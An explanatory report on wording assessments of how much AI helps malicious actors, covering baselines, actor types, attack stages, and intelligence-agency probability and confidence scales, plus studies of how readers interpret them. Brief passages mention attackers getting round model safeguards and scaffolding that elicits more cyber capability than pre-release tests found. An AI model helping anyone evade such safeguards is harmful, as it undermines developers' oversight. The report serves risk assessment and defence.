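# How to word judgments of AI misuse uplift for different kinds of attacker

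## What is an uplift judgment, and what must it tell its reader?

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with AI than without it. An uplift judgment is an assessor's statement about the uplift AI gives people who want to cause harm. It might address how much a chatbot would help an untrained person work towards a biological weapon, or what an AI coding tool adds to the work of a criminal gang. AI companies make such judgments before they release a model, and intelligence and cyber-security agencies make them when they forecast threats. These judgments cover only deliberate harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than a hundred experts, defines malicious use as using something "to intentionally cause harm", which excludes accidents.

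Much of the evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do, or help people do, things that could cause serious harm. In some of these, evaluators test only the model, by marking its answers to exam questions or by having specialists question it and rate how useful it would be. In an uplift study, researchers give people a task and compare how well they do with and without the AI system, using a separate group for each. Researchers can't legally or ethically set the real task, so they usually choose a harmless substitute, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Applying the result to real attackers therefore requires an inference, and readers need to know how large that inference is.

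### The comparison and its baseline

A capable model does not necessarily provide uplift, because any search engine might have turned up the same correct and alarming answer. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety tests should measure whether a model increases the harm its users can do, rather than whether it ever produces dangerous content. They point out that reports on red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools.

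The baseline is what the actor could achieve without the AI system under assessment, using the other tools they would have. Vaccaro and colleagues define those tools as open documents, search engines and common software. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for AI developers, also counts AI models that attackers already have. The choice of baseline can reverse the judgment. Suppose a company releases a model slightly better than one that anybody can download. Its uplift may be large compared with web search but almost nil compared with the downloadable model. A baseline that includes existing models can also hide a gradual rise in risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound over successive releases even when each one looked acceptable. Ten models in a row could each be correctly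 judged to give little uplift over the previous one, yet add up to a large uplift overall.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how four organisations define "uplift" and finds that their definitions contradict each other. RAND, a research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, reserves the term for harmful tasks and bad actors. Anthropic has a similar focus but gives no method for measuring uplift. OpenAI has used the word for changes between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. More recently, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described uplift both as a boost in capability and as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, which are different quantities. NIST, the US standards agency, has a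 draft on evaluating uplift open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

### Actor types and attack stages

An actor type is a class of potential attacker defined by skill, money, time and access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used three in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024. The top group was highly capable states. The middle group was other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised cyber-crime groups. The bottom group was less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. For chemical and biological weapons, the U.S. AI Safety Institute separates states from everyone else, whom it divides into organised violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors or small groups with little expertise. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares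 (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, add insiders, who can bypass the checks that stop an outsider.

These lists differ because skill is only one of the things that matter. A lone scientist with a doctorate may have no laboratory, and a gang may have money but no scientists. The ability to use AI well is a separate resource, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that assessors also consider whether an actor could get around a model's safeguards or retrain it on private data.

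An attack stage is one of the steps an attacker must complete to cause harm. The NCSC assessed five for cyber attacks: researching the target, deceiving people into giving access, making the hostile software, moving between machines inside a network, and carrying data out. For biology, Chan and colleagues ask evaluators to separately measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. AI may help a good deal at one stage and not at all at the next. Public harm often requires every stage, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes, and models help with only some of them. Someone who cannot obtain the materials gains little from perfect instructions. But modest help at the one stage that had always stopped an attacker can matter more than a lot of help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, therefore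 advises companies in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* to look for the bottlenecks in an attack and ask how AI affects them.

### One sentence and its readings

A typical uplift judgment might read, "The model is likely to give low-skilled actors moderate uplift." A manager at the company that built the model might conclude that an untrained person will probably finish some background reading a little faster than with a search engine. A health-security official might conclude that some amateurs could now complete an attack they would otherwise have failed at. A bank's security team might expect most petty fraudsters to send more scam messages this year, and better written ones. The sentence is consistent with all three readings, which call for quite different responses.

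Part of the trouble is the word "likely". Readers disagree about how high a probability it implies, which is why intelligence agencies publish official scales for such words. They can also disagree about what is likely. The assessor may think the model probably helps, but be unsure whether it helps anybody at all. Or the assessor may be sure that it helps, and mean that most low-skilled actors would benefit while a minority would not. Or the assessor may mean that low-skilled actors will probably use the model.

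"Low-skilled" is also vague. *Threat Models*, a scheme from the AI security company Irregular, puts non-technical people and technical non-experts at separate levels, and either group could be called low-skilled. Amazon's safety framework describes someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations as moderately skilled, but another assessor could reasonably call the same person a novice.

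The word "moderate" doesn't tell a reader how much uplift an attacker gets. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members' thresholds rest on words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and that developers have to use their own judgment about what these mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks Amazon's framework down because it never specifies how much uplift counts as material. "Moderate" also leaves the kind of gain unclear. Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth, and Irregular separates a gain in expertise from a gain in scale. A criminal who can now use the same attack on a thousand victims at once has gained only in scale. The Frontier Model Forum also leaves open whether to judge the gain to one attacker or the combined effect of small gains to a great many. Even when success rates are available, the same gain can look large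 as a multiple and small in percentage points.

The sentence also omits the baseline and the attack stage. "The model" could mean the product on sale or a version with its safeguards removed, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing both. The sentence also gives no time period, although a model can become more useful after its release without changing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have reportedly got more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release tests had found, by building software that lets the models plan and use tools.

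### Likelihood, size and confidence

Three of the missing or unclear elements are easy to confuse. Size is how much the actor gains, likelihood is how probable the assessor thinks a gain of that size is, and confidence is how sound the basis for the judgment is. They vary independently. An assessor may think it almost certain that novices gain a little and very unlikely that they gain a lot, and no single adjective can express both beliefs.

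Readers misread confidence more easily than any other part of an uplift judgment, and can mistake it for likelihood. Imagine two teams that both arrive at "likely", one after a trial with several hundred participants and the other after two specialists spent an afternoon with the model. Both state the same probability, but the second team's view could easily shift with the next piece of evidence, so a reader might sensibly pay for a better test before doing anything expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The developers were describing the limits of their evidence, so someone who repeats this as "the models probably help novices" has mistaken low confidence for high likelihood.

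The word "risk" also loses information. The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses the standard definition, in which risk combines the probability of a harm with its magnitude. This is useful for ranking problems, but a reader told only that a risk is "moderate" cannot tell whether the harm is likely but minor or unlikely but catastrophic.

### The seven items

If the invented sentence is to have one meaning, its reader needs seven things:

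1. The actor: which actor type, described by skill, money, time and access, including whether the actor faces the model's safeguards or has a way round them.
2. The outcome or attack stage: whether the help is with the whole attack or with one named part of it.
3. The baseline: the tools the same actor would otherwise have, and in particular whether these include earlier AI models.
4. The size of the uplift: how much changes, in a stated unit, and whether for one attacker or across many.
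5. The likelihood: how probable an uplift of that size is, attached to one identifiable claim.
6. The time horizon: the period for which the judgment is meant to hold.
7. The confidence, with its reasons: how good the evidence is, and what makes it good or poor.

Official guidance already covers most of this, but in different places. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to write threat profiles that name the actor, the task, how the actor would use the model, and the route to harm. Its advice on risk assessment covers likelihood, impact, the tools attackers already have, and areas of uncertainty. A developer could follow all of this guidance in a long internal file and still publish a one-line summary that includes only two of the seven items.

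Stating all seven items in every sentence would make a document unreadable, but an author can state some of them once for the whole document. The NCSC set a two-year horizon at the outset and stated its assumption that no breakthrough in transformative AI would occur in that time. Secrecy is a harder problem. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises care before publishing detailed threat scenarios, or risk estimates for specific scenarios, because they could help an attacker. It considers broad categories of actor and the general method often fit to share, and an author can name an outcome or a stage in general terms without describing how anyone would carry it out. If an item must stay secret, the author can at least say that it exists, so that readers do not fill the gap with a guess.

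### Two senses of "calibrated"

People often ask for uplift judgments in "calibrated" language, which can mean two things. It can mean that each likelihood word has a fixed probability range, so that "likely" stands for the same range every time it appears. The NCSC follows this practice for every assessment, judgment or prediction it makes. It can also mean that an assessor's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur.

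An agency can use its fixed vocabulary perfectly and still be wrong most of the time, and a forecaster with an excellent record can write "a real possibility" and leave readers unsure what probability was meant. Readers can check the vocabulary using only the document and its scale, but to check accuracy they need many past judgments with known outcomes. Those outcomes are scarce for uplift because catastrophic attacks are rare and a warning may lead a company to add the safeguard that prevents the harm. Even after an attack, nobody observes what the same attacker would have done without AI. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers compare past risk assessments with the actual effects of similar deployed models. That would start a track record, but an assessor who can show only a fixed vocabulary should not claim to be accurate.

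### Who acts on the judgment, and what a misreading costs

Developers use uplift judgments to decide whether a model needs further tests, stronger safeguards or a restricted release. Most of the large companies have written thresholds that trigger these measures. If managers mistake slight help at one stage of an attack for help with the entire attack, they may block answers that legitimate users need, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that overly aggressive safeguards hamper the people who defend networks. If they make the opposite mistake, they release the model without protection. Once a company has published a model's weights, which anyone can download and run, it cannot take them back.

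When governments misread an uplift judgment, the serious mistake is often about which attackers it covers. Company thresholds for cyber attacks mostly concern people with little skill, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that they generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be capable of the greatest harm. An official therefore can't assume that "below the threshold" covers hostile states. Chan and colleagues suggest that states may gain proportionally less because they can already do so much, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

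Defenders need an uplift judgment to state the stage of the attack and the time horizon, because "moderate uplift" alone doesn't help them choose between defenses. For example, a hospital with a fixed security budget would train its staff if AI mainly improves deceptive messages, but would speed up its software updates if AI mainly finds flaws in programs.

Vaccaro and colleagues hold that missing a model that pushes someone past a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm. Their argument is persuasive for an epidemic but weaker for ordinary fraud, where each loss is limited and defenders can use the same tools. In both cases, whoever has to decide what to do should be the one to weigh the two errors. An assessor who writes "likely" for something they think unlikely, because the outcome would be terrible, makes that decision for the reader without telling them.

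## How do intelligence agencies express likelihood and confidence?

American and British intelligence agencies tie each likelihood term to a published probability range and rate their confidence in a judgment separately. The ranges originated in a misunderstanding over two words in a Cold War report.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies sent policymakers a joint assessment of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They wrote that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped approve the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer jolted the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

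In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recounts putting the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates. Each had a different figure in mind for the chance of an attack, from about 20% to about 80%. They had reviewed and approved the sentence together, yet they disagreed about whether an attack was more likely than not.

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to give expressions of likelihood fixed meanings. They first assigned a number to each of eleven phrases, but soon decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. On the second try they started from the numbers and allowed only five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or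 take 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5.

Kent left "possible" off the scale. He wanted analysts to use it only for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate. He also wanted them never to pair it with an adjective such as "serious" or "distinct". He accepted "could" as a synonym, but noticed that it also describes ability. "The Soviets could develop this radar" might mean only that they have the skill to do it. Similarly, "a novice could misuse this model" might mean that a novice is able to misuse it or that a novice might actually do so.

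Kent never got the agencies of his day to agree on a fixed vocabulary. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. Other specialists already had their own meanings for the words. Aerial photo interpreters, for example, used "probable" for roughly what Kent called "almost certain".

### The American and British scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets their analytic rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive includes a seven-band scale for expressing likelihood. Britain also uses a seven-band scale, the PHIA yardstick, named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the first version in the early 2000s, and analysts across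 the British government now share an updated form (Defence Intelligence, 2023). PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current ranges.

| ICD 203 term | ICD 203 range | PHIA term | PHIA range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
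| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look more precise than it is. Some disagree, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in 1976.

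Some terms appear on both scales with different ranges. "Unlikely" covers 25 percentage points in ICD 203 but only about 10 on the PHIA yardstick. An American analyst who puts an event at 42% has to call it "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more alarming. "Likely" starts at 55% on both scales but runs to 80% in the US and about 75% in Britain. Anyone comparing an American and a British assessment of AI uplift needs to know which scale each author used.

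ODNI offers two sets of terms for likelihood and strongly encourages analysts not to mix them. Analysts who do must add a disclaimer. Without one, a reader who sees "likely" on one page and "probable" on the next may look for a difference the analyst didn't intend.

The British scale has six gaps of about five points each between its ranges, so roughly 30 of the 100 points have no term. Defence Intelligence explains that the scale is "not continuous to avoid a false impression of accuracy". The gaps remind readers that the edges are approximate, but choosing a word near an edge is still difficult. An analyst who would say 22% if pressed has to pick "highly unlikely" or "unlikely", and the reader cannot tell whether the estimate was rounded up or down. An analyst who thinks the chance is exactly even has no term to use, because "realistic possibility" stops short of 50% and "likely" begins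 at about 55%.

On the British scale, "realistic possibility" means that an event is slightly less likely to happen than not. A reader without the yardstick might think it means only that the event is not far-fetched. Kent wanted to ban phrases like this, which put an adjective in front of "possibility", although PHIA has given this one a range. Evaluators who cannot rule out that a model helps novices should not call it a "realistic possibility", because they would be claiming nearly even odds. Kent would have let them write "possible" on its own. PHIA discourages words such as "might" when they imply a judgment without making clear what it is. The British scale has no term for being unable to estimate the odds, so an evaluator in that position should explain it in a full sentence.

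Kent noticed a related problem with calling a chance of around 30% "unlikely". When the outcome is grave, that chance is highly significant, and the word will probably sound more dismissive than the analyst intends. Both modern scales still put 30% under "unlikely". Kent suggested adding a few words, and an evaluator could likewise write "unlikely, but with roughly a one-in-three chance".

The lowest probability bands are too wide for describing the risk of catastrophes. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) points out that "remote" could mean one in a hundred, one in a thousand or one in a million. Cold War analysts regularly told policymakers that the risk of a Soviet attack was low, but a yearly risk of 1% would have called for very different policies from a yearly risk of 0.01%. ICD 203 has no term for anything below 1%. PHIA's "remote chance" covers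 everything from just above zero to about 5%, so if an AI model raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.01% to 1%, a British analyst would still call it a "remote chance".

### Analytic confidence

PHIA describes analytic confidence as the "soundness and stability of the foundations" beneath an assessment of likelihood, and rates it high, moderate or low. Analysts choose a rating by considering their information base (the evidence and its sources), their analytical rigour (how they examined that evidence), and complexity and volatility, which include how fast the situation is changing. They then explain in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

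Volatility matters a great deal for AI. Confidence in a judgment about next year's attackers could be moderate or low if it rests on a trial of last year's model, even though a large, careful trial might do well on evidence and rigour.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence allows analysts to base their confidence in a judgment on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of their sources, and on their understanding of the topic. It forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We assess with low confidence that an attack is very likely" breaks this rule, and a reader could easily take "low" to weaken "very likely".

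The rule that analysts must state likelihood and confidence separately began with complaints from senior readers, according to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, responded by telling analysts who wrote for the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council to follow it. ODNI extended the rule to all agencies in 2015.

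The university's researchers complained that ODNI had required confidence levels in 2007 without defining them. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about the criteria. All put most weight on the quality of sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most reports. ODNI's 2015 version named some factors on which confidence may rest, but still did not explain what separates high from moderate. British analysts do share a set of criteria and a tool for applying them, although PHIA's public guidance does not show where one rating ends and the next begins.

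Analysts can ignore even their own clear definitions. Friedman and Zeckhauser found an example in a 2007 US estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. The analysts defined confidence by the quality of their evidence, but in their key judgments they used the word 19 times to convey how probable something was. They never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same prediction. When they assessed "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by mid-2007, a reader could not tell whether the chance that it had restarted was nearer 20% or 60%.

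Friedman and Zeckhauser blame the belief that every question has one right answer and that an analyst should get as close to certainty as possible. An analyst who works this way will tend to treat strong evidence and high probability as the same thing. But anyone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and still be unable to predict the toss. The Iran estimate also called it "unlikely" that the country would be able to enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. Friedman and Zeckhauser show that this was consistent with either a 10% or a 40% chance, based on either reliable information or speculation. A policymaker might respond differently to each of the four combinations.

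Likelihood and confidence are still easily confused. In January 2025 the CIA publicly assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was "more likely than a natural origin" (The Washington Times, 2025). One reader might conclude that the CIA thought a research-related origin only slightly more probable, and another that it leaned strongly that way on thin evidence. "More likely than" fits both readings, since it could mean 51% or 90%.

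### A highly likely event judged with low confidence

Suppose an evaluator has to judge whether a new AI model will save petty fraudsters time in writing messages, compared with the free models they already use. The only evidence is six small tests of similar models, all of which found a saving. Laplace's rule of succession turns this record into a probability by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (6 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 87.5%. That is "highly likely" on the PHIA yardstick and "very likely" under ICD 203.

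If a seventh test finds no saving, the figure drops to 7/9, or about 78%, and no longer fits either term. Another evaluator might have run 78 tests, of which 69 found a saving. The formula gives 70/80, again 87.5%, but one contrary result would lower this only to 70/81, or about 86%. Both evaluators should report the same likelihood, but the one with six tests should report low confidence because a single new result could change the published term.

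That evaluator might write: "Over the next twelve months, the model is highly likely to save low-skilled fraudsters time in writing messages, compared with free models. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have only six small tests, all of older models, and better free models may appear within months." A larger test of the new model would raise the evaluator's confidence and might raise or lower the likelihood.

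Some analysts would object to the pairing. The National Intelligence University researchers gave a similar hypothetical example, in which analysts judge with low confidence that one country "almost certainly" will invade another. They called this nonsensical because the factors that matter for likelihood matter equally for confidence. The formula supports their objection at the top of the scale. Even an unbroken record needs eighteen tests to reach 95%, where "almost certain" begins, so an evaluator who claimed near-certainty after six would overstate the evidence. "Highly likely" with low confidence is still coherent. An evaluator with plenty of evidence may also have reason for low confidence if the subject is changing quickly.

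### Assumptions, alternatives, indicators and changes

ODNI also expects analysts to state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap in the evidence, and to explain what follows if it is false. Judgments based on uplift studies nearly always assume that success at the harmless substitute task is a good guide to success at the real one. If it is a poor guide, the evaluator's estimate could be too high or too low, and the evaluator should tell readers which error seems more likely.

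Analysts should also assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an improbable event would have severe effects. Friedman and Zeckhauser reviewed 379 declassified US estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found that 200 examined only one possibility. They preferred a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union, which described four scenarios and gave each a rough probability. In an uplift study, alternative explanations might be that the group with AI happened to include more experienced people, or that the model helps only users who already have some training.

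Indicators are observations that would change a judgment or make it more certain. If somebody released a free model of equal ability, the uplift from the assessed model would fall. If investigators found criminals routinely getting round the assessed model's safeguards, an evaluator who had assumed they would hold would need to revise the judgment upwards. If evaluators list indicators in advance, readers can tell when a published judgment has gone out of date.

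Analysts must also state whether a major judgment differs from earlier ones, and explain how new information or different reasoning led to it. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reports that the CIA's finding did not result from any new intelligence, which readers could not have guessed from the conclusion alone. A rise in an AI developer's uplift rating between two releases needs the same kind of explanation, because the newer model may be more capable, or the developer may have improved its test or changed the baseline.

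Britain's PHIA (2025) asks in its Common Analytical Standards for judgments that evidence could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. ODNI similarly asks analysts to address the "likelihood, timing, and nature" of an outcome. "The model may provide some uplift" meets neither standard, because it gives no probability or date and almost no result could contradict it.

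The scales have been stable. PHIA lists no update to its guidance since publishing it in March 2025. American legislators have concentrated on how well analysts follow the rules. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires a dedicated training course on the analytic standards and requires intelligence agencies to survey their staff about objectivity. A later bill would write much of ICD 203 into law, including the requirement to use its likelihood terms. Most reports of 300 words or more would need a section explaining their sources, uncertainties, assumptions, alternatives and changes. The bill does not define confidence levels or include the rule against combining confidence and likelihood in one sentence. In August, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommended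 that the bill pass.

### The size of the effect

Neither scale measures the size of an effect, so neither defines "moderate" in "moderate uplift". *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion article to Kent's essay, separates words for probability from words for quantity, such as "few" and "several", but ODNI and PHIA have since standardised only the probability words. PHIA also uses "moderate" as a confidence rating, so a report that gives "moderate uplift" with "moderate confidence" uses the same word for two unrelated things.

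An evaluator can solve this by stating the size of the effect in the claim, as in "It is highly likely that the model raises the share of novices who complete the task by at least ten percentage points." The same evidence might justify "almost certain" if the threshold were one point, but only "unlikely" if it were forty. An evaluator can therefore make the same result sound alarming or reassuring by choosing the threshold, and a reader who sees only the likelihood term cannot detect this.

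## What do readers take probability words to mean?

Kent's colleagues took "a serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Psychologists have since asked thousands of people what probability words mean to them, and the answers vary just as widely. An official scale does little to reduce this variation if it sits in an appendix, but considerably more if the author prints the range beside the word.

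### How the experiments work

In the simplest experiment, people read a sentence such as "An attack is unlikely this year" and give three numbers: their best guess at the probability the author had in mind, and the lowest and highest it could be. Researchers check whether the best guess falls inside the range officially assigned to the word, or how much the reader's range overlaps with it. Some also ask about the word on its own, to find out how people normally use it.

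A membership function shows how well a word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked intelligence analysts to rate the fit of each word at 10-point intervals from 0% to 100%. For a larger public survey, they had only each reader's lowest number, best guess and highest number for a word, so they drew a straight line up from the lowest number to the best guess and another down to the highest.

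Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 10%, but could mean anything from 0% to 30%. The phrase's membership, or how well it fits a given probability, is 1 at 10%, 0.5 at 20% and 0 at 30%. The same reader thinks "unlikely" means 30%, but could mean anything from 10% to 50%. Its membership is 0 at 10%, 0.5 at 20% and 1 at 30%. The two lines cross at 20%, which is this reader's boundary between the terms. Researchers average many readers' membership functions and find where the averages cross. The resulting scale is based on how people use the words, whereas committees usually write official scales.

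### The climate panel's words

Much of the evidence concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. On its scale, "very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which 223 people from around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the official scale at any time. A third saw the official range beside each probability word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

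The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% among people who saw no range in the sentence, more than three times the official ceiling, and 17% among people who saw a range beside the word. The 33% figure includes the group with the button, which did only slightly better than the group without it. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Across the four main terms, the share of best guesses outside the official range fell from 53% to 41% when the sentence included the range.

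Confusing wording probably doesn't explain much of the 33%. The researchers had rewritten some of the panel's sentences to get enough negative ones, and one rewrite called it "very unlikely" that heat waves and other extremes would "not continue to become more frequent". A double negative like this could confuse anybody, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

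*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, the public read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Part of the survey repeated the earlier comparison between people who could consult the scale and people who saw the range in every sentence. Putting the range in the sentence raised the share of estimates that matched the official range from about 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from about 19% to 37% for "very likely". The improvements for "unlikely" and "likely" were smaller. Seeing the range also made interpretations more similar across languages, which is useful for governments that share assessments with allies.

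Even so, most people gave an estimate outside a range they could see. Some may have answered with their own opinion of climate change instead of what they thought the author meant. Similarly, a printed range may have little effect on readers of uplift judgments who already consider AI risk exaggerated or dire.

Readers notice how precise a range is. In the Illinois experiment, 39% of the ranges people gave fell entirely within the official range when they had seen a narrower one, compared with 22% when they had seen the official range itself. Budescu therefore recommends that authors narrow the official range when their evidence allows it, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)" where the scale permits 60% to 85%. This also reduces the risk that readers will mistake the official range, which only defines the word, for the author's uncertainty about the particular event.

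### The American intelligence scale

The IPCC's scale is awkward because its ranges overlap. An event with a 95% chance is officially both "likely" and "very likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 scale, whose ranges don't overlap. Their participants were 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian. Each read eight statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats.

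| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap with the official range | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appeared when they pointed at the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

The researchers calculated overlap by dividing the width of the range that the reader's and official ranges shared by the full span they covered together. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and the official range was 5–20%, they shared 10 points out of 19, or 53%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this penalises precise readers. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% agrees completely with the official 55–80%, but scores only 40%. Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data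 with a measure that scores such a reader at 100%. Agreement rose in every format, and was still higher with the brackets.

The linked table failed mainly because people didn't open it. Only 47% of those who had the link clicked on it, and they did so for an average of two of the eight statements. Their overlap was still only 44%. An AI developer that defines its likelihood terms in an appendix should expect similar results, even if the definitions are excellent.

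The order of the word and the number also affects how readers interpret them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". Readers who saw the word first tended to think of outcomes at the very end of the possible range, or beyond it, much like readers who saw only the word. Readers who saw the number first gave answers spread fairly evenly around the correct one. An evaluator who uses both would therefore do better to put the number first.

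### Scales built from readers' own usage

An agency could change its scale to match what readers already take the words to mean, instead of teaching them the official meanings. Ho and colleagues built such a scale for the IPCC's four main terms from the answers of more than 300 Americans, and tested it on people in Britain and Australia. About 43% of best guesses at what the terms meant fell inside the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the official ones.

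However, "likely" runs from 40% to 75% on the new scale, so an author could call an event likely while expecting it not to happen. "Very unlikely" covers everything up to 15%, which makes it even less useful for describing rare events than the official term. Some of the improvement also occurs simply because a wider range includes more answers.

The same researchers built a second scale from the ratings of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the British analysts' readings fell inside the new ranges, compared with 53% for the official American scale and 56% for the British scale then in use. For most words, the British analysts' readings were closer to the American scale than to the British one.

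Nearly all of the new scale's lead over the American one came from the two ends of the scale. When Ho and colleagues left out "remote chance" and "almost certain", the American scale scored 81% and the new one 79%. For "remote chance", none of the British readings fell inside the American range of 1–5%. The method may partly explain this. The Canadian analysts could rate only multiples of ten, and if the British analysts had the same choices, one who thought "remote chance" meant 3% could not have recorded that.

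The British analysts' readings of "remote chance" also show why an average can mislead. Most of the analysts understood the term roughly as intended, and 19 of the 25 who answered put it at 10% or below. The other six must have averaged at least 38%, which raised the overall average to 16.8% and made it look as if analysts in general read the term far too high. If a warning about a catastrophe goes to 25 officials, the few who misread it may well include the person who has to act on it.

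### A warning about a catastrophic attack

An evaluator might write, "There is a remote chance that the model will help a novice carry out a mass-casualty attack this year," and mean a probability of one in a thousand. Researchers have identified four influences that could distort how readers interpret this sentence.

Readers take extreme terms to mean probabilities closer to the middle of the scale than the writer intended, as they did in the climate surveys. A reader who interpreted the term as the British analysts did on average would take the evaluator to mean about 17%, roughly 170 times the intended probability. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies and found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. In European guidance on the side effects of medicines, "rare" means between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000,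 so the average reader overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold.

The drift toward the middle is less reliable for milder terms. Wintle and colleagues found it for the most extreme terms on the American scale, though more weakly than in the climate surveys. But readers put "unlikely" and "likely" at 29% and 73% on average, slightly further from the middle than the centres of the official ranges. In a comparable climate survey the averages were 44% and 54%, so readers hardly distinguished the two words. The form of the scale may explain some of the difference. Harris and colleagues found less drift when readers saw both ends of a range, as in "0–33%", than when they saw only "<33%". An evaluator who prints a range beside "remote chance" should therefore give both ends, and should make the range much narrower than the official one.

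Probability words also direct attention, an effect the psychologists Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun called directionality. *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* explains that a positive phrase such as "possible" makes people think about how the event might happen, while a negative one such as "unlikely" makes them think about how it might not. Two phrases can therefore imply the same probability and lead to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues recount an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would work as when they read that this was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given both phrases the same numerical probability.

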